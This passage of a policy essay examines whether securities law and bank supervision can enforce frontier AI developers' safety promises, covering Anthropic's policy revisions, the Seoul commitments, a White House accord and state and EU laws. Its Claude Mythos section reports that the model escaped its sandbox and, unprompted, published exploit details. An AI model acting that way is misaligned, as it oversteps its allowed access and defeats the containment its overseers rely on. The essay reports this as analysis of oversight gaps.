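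Under Section 11, the investors could claim the fall of $9 a share without showing that anyone had lied. If the company proved that a general drop in technology shares caused $6 of it, $3 would remain, or $300 million if every share in the offering qualified. Under Rule 10b-5, the investors would also have to prove intent or recklessness, which would be difficult if the manager who approved the early release had never told the people who wrote the prospectus. But that failure to tell them might help the SEC after the listing, if it showed that the company had no reliable procedure for passing on such information.

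The developer could also keep this promise with little gain in safety, by giving the tester only four days or a version of the model with fewer abilities. Investors might then argue that the sentence was a half-truth, as in the Vale case, but they would first need to know about the restrictions. A larger problem is that the promise requires testing only before release, so a developer could use an untested model internally for months to write its code and run its research.

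The developer could also abandon the policy after the offering. If the sentence was true when the registration statement took effect, a later change in practice would not make it false under Section 11. The developer would have to stop repeating the promise in new reports, and courts differ on whether it would have to announce the change. Securities law therefore gives investors some protection if the developer is already breaking its promise, but very little if the developer drops the promise later.

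### Why a developer might promise less

A careful lawyer would probably have rewritten the testing promise before the offering, perhaps as "we generally seek outside testing before major releases, but may not always do so". Investors would struggle to prove this version false, which would remove most of the legal risk. But the developer could still release the same model on the same day, and the criminals would have the same help.

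The main weakness of relying on securities law for AI safety is that investors and the SEC can act against a misleading statement, but cannot use these provisions to stop a dangerous release that the developer has described accurately. A company that promises a great deal and falls slightly short may be in more legal trouble than one that promises nothing. Anthropic is evidently aware of the risk, since it warned investors that its public statements about AI risks "may be used against us in litigation" (Chakravorti, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*).

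SEC rules require a developer to describe the material risks of the investment in its prospectus, so it cannot avoid liability there by saying nothing. But they do not require it to adopt a safety policy, and it can disclose those risks without making any safety promises.

It is hard to tell how far this pushes developers towards weaker commitments. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic played down its willingness to bear real costs for safety, but nobody outside the company can compare the filing with what it would have written without the threat of liability. Developers also have commercial reasons to promise more. Ortutay notes that Anthropic attracts business customers by stressing safety, and a bank choosing between two similar models may prefer the developer that commits to outside tests. But Anthropic also lists "political backlash" over its position on safety as a risk, according to *Anthropic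 IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026).

Chakravorti criticizes the prospectus more broadly for covering the losses AI could cause Anthropic's shareholders but not the harm its products could do to everyone else. Securities law produces this result. If a model's mistake cost hospitals $2 billion but cost its developer only $20 million in settlements, a developer worth $1 trillion could reasonably treat the mistake as immaterial to its investors, unless it also threatened the company's reputation or invited new regulation. Chakravorti proposes a separate "Public Risk Statement" for these wider harms. He notes that Delaware law already requires public benefit corporations to report periodically on how they have served the people they affect. Anthropic's reports so far, he says, describe effort more than results.

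Defenders of disclosure can fairly say that accurate information is useful outside lawsuits too. Brian Mulberry, an investment strategist whom Ortutay quotes, praises the transparency required of public companies in US markets. To describe its risks accurately, a developer has to collect information from its safety staff, and its directors have to read the result because they are personally liable for it. Other authorities can also use the filing. For example, an official investigating AI cyberattacks now has Anthropic's account of its models' break-ins in a document that its executives signed.

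Investors have shown little sign of holding Anthropic back. They bought about $81 billion of its shares after 93 pages of warnings, and those who come to regret it will have few ways to change the company's conduct and will usually find it easier to sell. The founders' special share carries 50.1 percent of the vote on most matters, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are meant to be financially disinterested, elects most of the board. Shareholders who together own at least $2 million of shares or 2 percent of the company, whichever is less, can sue in Delaware if they think the directors have failed to balance the company's duties. But the directors need only have made an informed and disinterested decision that a person of sound judgment could approve.

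The trust is better placed to act on bad news because it can remove the directors it elects. A bank that rents a model also benefits, because it can quote the prospectus when it asks the developer about past incidents. A developer that has told its shareholders about a break-in will find it hard to tell a customer that the subject is confidential. But if the prospectus turns out to be wrong, a bank that only rents the model cannot sue under Section 11.

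## Which frontier safety commitments these routes reach

Lawmakers wrote the duties about suppliers and investors to protect banks and shareholders, so it is partly luck if those duties also help enforce a promise about frontier safety. To enforce such a promise, a supervisor needs a duty that covers it, a way to detect a breach, and a sanction that would hurt the developer itself. Few promises meet all three conditions, and the promise to stop work on a dangerous model is far from meeting them.

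### What developers have promised

At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each agreed to assess a model's risks before releasing it, to set thresholds beyond which severe risks would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds. Each company chose its own thresholds, and nobody had the job of judging them. The companies also promised to protect their unreleased model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model, which a thief could copy and run), to share information about risks, and to explain how outsiders take part in their assessments.

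OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 tracks three dangerous abilities: helping people make biological and chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research. A model that reaches the "High" level needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 works similarly but also covers harmful manipulation of people. Both companies qualified their commitments. OpenAI may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, and Google DeepMind noted that its measures would protect society only if other developers took similar ones.

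Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which reached version 3.4 on 8 July, sets four thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, one concerns heavily used models that people depend on and that could carry out disastrous sabotage, and one concerns models that could automate AI research.

The newest promises are in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers. A company should have internal controls on what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, an internal team to check those controls, an outside auditor or evaluator to assess them, and an independent board committee to receive reports from all of them. The accord creates no regulatory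 requirements. Trump called it "morally binding", and Anthropic's Dario Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026).

The accord had no dates until the White House announced some on 3 December. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the companies' agreement to "form an internal team and hire an external auditor" by 31 December 2026. They must also announce a timetable for their technical controls by then. By 31 January 2027, they must have minimum internal standards in place and will "aim" to have the board committee meet. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

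This structure resembles that of large banks, which also have controls, a team that checks them, auditors and a board committee. Jay Clayton, who chairs the White House task force, ran the SEC from 2017 to 2020, which may partly explain the resemblance. Unlike a bank, though, a developer under the accord has no examiner who can ask whether any of it works, only an auditor that the developer chose and pays.

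### How Anthropic rewrote its policy

Anthropic's policy shows how easily a developer can change a voluntary promise. Earlier versions committed the company not to train or deploy a model without adequate safeguards, whatever other developers did. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment. It separates what Anthropic plans to do by itself from its recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". The policy also no longer lists the specific controls that future models would need. Instead, a developer should make a "strong argument" that the risk is contained.

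Anthropic's reason was a collective action problem. If a careful developer paused while others carried on with weak safeguards, the others would set the pace and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic accepted that this had not yet happened, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

Under the new version, Anthropic now also publishes a roadmap of safety goals, which it calls "not hard commitments", and grades its own progress. Every three to six months it publishes a Risk Report on its models, its safeguards and whether it thinks the benefits justify the risks. It also made new promises that depend on its competitors. If it has a clear lead in building a model that could automate AI research, it will delay development and deployment until it can make the strong argument. If every competitor with such a model has strong safeguards, it will match them,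 and delay if it has to.

These promises do not cover the case in which a close competitor has weak safeguards. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, considers this case the most likely. He mainly objects that no step in the policy can block a release, and that Anthropic decides for itself whether its argument is strong enough. He also criticises Anthropic for removing cyberattacks and radiological and nuclear weapons from the list of risks. But he welcomes the new attention to sabotage, and he accepts the argument by Anthropic's Holden Karnofsky that reports are more likely to be candid if they cannot block a release.

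Anthropic's reason is serious because a pause that only sends customers to a less careful rival could make the world less safe. But the same reasoning would excuse almost any release as long as a rival was close behind, and only Anthropic knows how close it believes its rivals are. The change also fits poorly with the Seoul commitments, under which a company should not deploy a model whose risks it cannot keep below its thresholds. Anthropic still lists its policy among the ways it is "meeting and working towards" those commitments, a claim that is hard to disprove because each company sets its own thresholds.

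Anthropic's board can approve a change after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, and the company only has to publish it by the day it takes effect. The company issued four more versions between April and July 2026. One of these slightly strengthened outside control by letting the trust demand an external review and approve the reviewers. If a bank chose Anthropic in 2025 partly because the company promised not to deploy without adequate safeguards, the bank had no say in the February change and no remedy unless its contract repeated the promise.

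### Five commitments compared

The table covers both ways financial supervision can affect a developer, through the banks that use its models and through what the developer tells investors.

| Commitment | Is there a financial duty to attach it to? | Can a supervisor see a breach? | Is there a sanction that reaches the developer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | Partly: banks must test the models they use | Partly, from published results and banks' own tests | Only for misleading investors |
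| Threshold for halting | No | Almost never | Only for misleading investors |
| Security of model weights | Partly: banks must protect their data, and listed developers must disclose material thefts | Sometimes, through an audit or after a theft | For hiding a material theft or misleading investors, but rarely for weak security |
| Incident reporting | Yes for serious outages and material security breaches, but usually not for dangerous behaviour in tests | Usually for outages, rarely for incidents in the laboratory | Yes, where a reporting duty applies |
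| Outside review | Partly: some banks need audit rights over security and resilience | Whether a report exists, but hardly what the reviewer saw | Only for misleading investors |

Testing before release is the commitment closest to what banks already have to do, but banks test only for their own risks. Suppose a developer promises 30 days of tests for biological risks and stops after ten. A bank that uses the developer's model in an agent to read invoices would notice nothing, because the agent would read them as well as before. Even if an examiner spotted the shortened testing in the model's system card, she would have no finding to make against the bank. The SEC could act if the developer had told investors about the 30-day commitment, so the last column is a qualified "no".

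Most supervisors cannot enforce a developer's promise to halt development, because no general duty in finance requires a company to stop developing a product that might endanger the public. European authorities can, as a last resort, make banks stop using a critical supplier's service, but the supplier could continue to train the model and sell it to everyone else.

A supervisor would also find it very hard to tell whether a developer had crossed its threshold. One way to cross Anthropic's threshold for automated research is for AI progress to double in speed, so that two years' progress takes one. In the policy's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, a ninefold gain, so doubling the speed would mean an 81-fold gain in a year. Anthropic would then have to judge whether AI's own contribution had plausibly caused much of the increase. Only the company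 has the data for this, and it revised the test in April and again in July. Investors would therefore have a good case only if Anthropic had secretly concluded that a model was past the threshold and told them it was not.

These routes partly reach commitments to secure model weights, because a bank's concerns overlap with the public's. If a developer protects its weights and its customers' data with the same controls, a bank's auditor who finds a flaw in them has found a risk to both. But a thief could copy the weights without touching the bank's data or interrupting its service, and the bank would then have lost nothing its supervisor requires it to protect.

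Securities law does more if the developer is a listed company. A 2023 SEC rule requires listed companies to disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, unless the US attorney general allows a delay for national security or public safety. The theft of model weights that cost billions of dollars to train would probably be material. But the rule requires only disclosure, so a company that had guarded its weights badly could still comply by reporting the theft.

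Incident reporting has the firmest legal basis, but mostly for incidents that harm banks or shareholders. The duties to warn banks about outages do not cover a model that escapes from a test environment while the service stays online. The SEC's rule covers incidents that endanger a company's own systems and information, so it may not apply when Anthropic's models broke into other organisations' systems. According to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026), the White House task force told developers in October to report rogue behaviour. However, the accord behind the task force's work is voluntary.

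Anthropic's policy provides for outside review, which sounds like the audits that supervisors already rely on, but it requires a full external review in only two cases. The first is when the trust asks for one. The second is when a Risk Report covers a model past the automated research threshold and the public version leaves out so much that readers can't judge its conclusions. Reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and they may publish their criticisms. But they get the report at about the same time as the board and have 30 days to comment, so Anthropic could deploy the model before they finish.

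A bank can ask to see the review, and its supervisor can ask the bank whether it asked. Neither can easily find out whether the reviewer tested the version of the model that customers use. US law requires listed companies to have their financial statements audited, and a public board inspects the auditors. No comparable body inspects the auditors that developers must hire by 31 December.

### Claude Mythos Preview

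The clearest test so far of what financial supervisors can do about a frontier model came in April 2026. On 7 April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and declined to release it to the public because it was so good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity in the Financial Sector*, an International Monetary Fund note by Adrian, Gaidosch and colleagues (2026), reports that the model scored 84 percent on a test of attacks on the Firefox browser, against 15.2 percent for the previous leading model. It found thousands of serious flaws unknown to the software's makers, including one 27 years old. In a controlled test it escaped its sandbox, reached the internet and, without instruction, published details of how to exploit a flaw.

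Anthropic let a small group of companies, including Amazon, Apple and JPMorgan Chase, use the model to find and fix weaknesses in important software. It called this Project Glasswing.

Also on 7 April, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, called the heads of Bank of America, Citigroup, Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley and Wells Fargo to the Treasury. They wanted to make sure the banks knew about the risks from Mythos and similar models and were defending their systems, according to Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026). Canada's central bank met the country's major lenders that Friday, and the Bank of England planned a similar meeting.

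Anthropic appears to have made its own decision to restrict the model. *A Procedural Framework for Frontier-AI Cyber Risk Convenings*, an article on the legal blog Notice & Comment, says that the company did so after internal tests. Kevin Hassett, the president's economic adviser, described a larger role for officials, saying that Anthropic had agreed to hold back the public release "until our officials have figured everything out". Both accounts could be partly right. The meeting with the banks can't have caused the restriction, because Anthropic announced it that same day. But the company had already been discussing the model with officials, who may have influenced how long the restriction lasted.

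Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy did not require it to hold the model back on these grounds, because version 3.0 had removed cyberattacks from the policy's list of risks six weeks earlier. The company's most visible act of restraint therefore went beyond its main safety policy. This counts in its favour, but different managers could have released the model without breaking a threshold in that policy. Anthropic's separate compliance framework for legal requirements does cover cyberattacks, but it is unclear whether that framework affected the decision.

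Bessent and Powell asked the banks to take precautions, and the Treasury sought access to the model for itself. Neither request created a rule. According to Notice & Comment, the meeting left no written record, and officials gave no public account of it.

The banks may still find the warning hard to ignore. If hackers later breached one, shareholders could argue that its directors had disregarded a warning from the country's two most senior financial officials. The Federal Trade Commission could argue, for similar reasons, that the bank's security had been unreasonable. No court has ruled on such a claim. Notice & Comment recommends that the agencies write a confidential summary of any future meeting, which each bank would have to pass to its board's risk committee. Officials might prefer to leave no record, since it could come out in a lawsuit and would limit what they could ask for next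 time. An unwritten warning can become a de facto obligation just as a guideline can, but it is even harder for a bank to check whether it has complied, because its lawyers have to guess what the warning required.

Supervisors applied duties only to the banks. A bank must run its systems safely, so it has to repair weaknesses that a new AI model can find. Jamie Dimon, JPMorgan's chief executive, said in May that the bank had hundreds of people working on this full time.

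That month the Federal Reserve and the OCC paused some of their cyber examinations of the largest banks to give them time to strengthen their systems, according to unnamed sources in *Wall Street Watchdogs Pause Some Cyber Exams After Mythos Shock* (Noonan, Johnson and colleagues, 2026). The sources also said that the OCC was trying out Mythos, that examiners were still dealing with the banks on cybersecurity, and that a later examination did not mean less oversight. The pause may have been sensible, since the staff who answer examiners' questions are often the ones who repair the systems, but it shows that formal examination was not central to the response.

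Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate's banking committee, thought the agencies were weakening their powers at the worst time. In a letter to Bessent on 3 June (Senate Banking Committee, 2026), she attacked the plan to narrow the meaning of an unsafe or unsound practice. She argued that examiners would struggle to show that a flaw nobody had yet exploited was "likely" to cause material harm. Mythos had just found thousands of such flaws. She also criticised cuts to examination staff and complained that officials had "merely convened a meeting" with bank chiefs.

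Warren's objection has some force, and the OCC and FDIC partly met it in the final rule with their concession on poor security updates. But even the broader powers she wanted to keep would only have helped examiners make banks defend themselves. They would not have let examiners question Anthropic's decision to build the model, or its plan, announced in late May, to release models of the same class within weeks.

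Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes (2026) report in *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* that by October three US regulators were also asking banks whether they used Chinese models, whether they used AI agents in cyber defence, and whether they could control increasingly autonomous systems. The Bank of England and the European Central Bank were pressing banks to improve their plans for recovering from an attack. These are reasonable things to ask of a bank, but a bank could respond to all of them without involving an AI developer.

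The episode also gave Anthropic leverage over the banks, the reverse of what is usually assumed. Banks hoped for early access to Mythos, and Anthropic decided which got it first. A bank that depends on a developer to learn about vulnerabilities in its own systems is in a weak position to threaten to switch to a competitor.

### Laws that apply to developers directly

California, New York and the European Union have taken the simpler course of putting duties on the developer.

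California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires any developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue that trains a model using more than a set amount of computing power to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must explain how the developer sets and applies its thresholds, secures its unreleased weights and uses outside assessors. The developer must also report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. It still chooses what most of the framework says, and can change it if it publishes the new version with its reasons within 30 days. But breaking a promise while it is in the framework violates the law, and the state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

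Anthropic has responded by keeping two documents. Its Frontier Compliance Framework serves SB 53 and other legal requirements, while the Responsible Scaling Policy "remains our voluntary safety policy". This lets the company set more ambitious goals in the voluntary policy than it would risk in an enforceable one. It also means the state can most easily enforce the promises Anthropic has chosen to put in the compliance document. That document is broader in one respect, because it also covers cyberattacks and nuclear and radiological weapons.

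New York's RAISE Act, due to apply from January 2027, is similar but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and allows penalties of up to $3 million for repeated violations. It also sets up an office to oversee large developers within the state's Department of Financial Services, which wrote the letter on insurers' use of AI. A financial supervisor will therefore deal with frontier developers directly, but this took a new law because the department's general duties for banks and insurers would not have covered them.

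The EU's AI Act goes furthest. It requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, describes how to do this. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. A developer that refuses to sign must still show by other means that it meets these duties. Financial supervisors attach guidelines to general duties in much the same way.

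Under the code, a signatory should go ahead with a model only if it judges the serious risks acceptable by criteria it has set out in advance. This is the closest any of these texts comes to an enforceable promise to halt. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand information, restrict a model's sale and fine its developer up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with revenue of $40 billion a year, the fine could reach $1.2 billion, compared with California's maximum of $1 million.

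The US government has no equivalent law. An executive order of 2 June 2026 created a voluntary arrangement for officials to examine some advanced models before release, a change of course that Mondaq attributes to new frontier models. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that developers and officials agreed on a framework for these examinations in August, but that the government kept the text private. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), advocacy groups asked the president to publish it. The secrecy also keeps the framework out of financial supervision, because examiners can't cite a standard that banks have never seen and investors can't tell whether a developer has departed from it.

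### What financial supervision adds

Where these laws apply, the financial route adds least on testing and halting, because the AI Act already gives the developer duties on both. It adds more on disclosure. Suppose thieves copy a listed developer's newest weights, but nobody has yet used them to hurt anyone. SB 53 counts a theft of weights as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury, so the developer may not have to report the theft to California. A signatory of the EU code would have to tell the European authorities within five days, but not the public. The SEC's rule would require the company to disclose the theft publicly within four business days of deciding that it was material, and banks could then start preparing for attacks by whoever had the model.

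Under securities law, a false statement about testing in a prospectus could also cost a developer hundreds of millions of dollars in damages, compared with $1 million for the same statement under California's SB 53. And private investors can sue even if officials have other priorities, whereas only the state attorney general can enforce SB 53.

The accord may gain some force this way. From January 2027, a listed signatory will probably have to decide what to tell investors about its auditor and its board committee. If it reports that the auditor has assessed its controls, it risks a penalty if that is false, even though the accord itself carries none. It could avoid most of this risk by reporting only that it has hired an auditor, which is all the December deadline requires.

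Hundreds of banks test models for their own purposes, and their results do not depend on what the developer chooses to publish. If many banks found that a new version obeyed hidden instructions more often than its system card suggested, supervisors who compared the banks' records could notice before anyone else. If the supervisors were allowed to share this finding, they could tell an AI regulator what to investigate.
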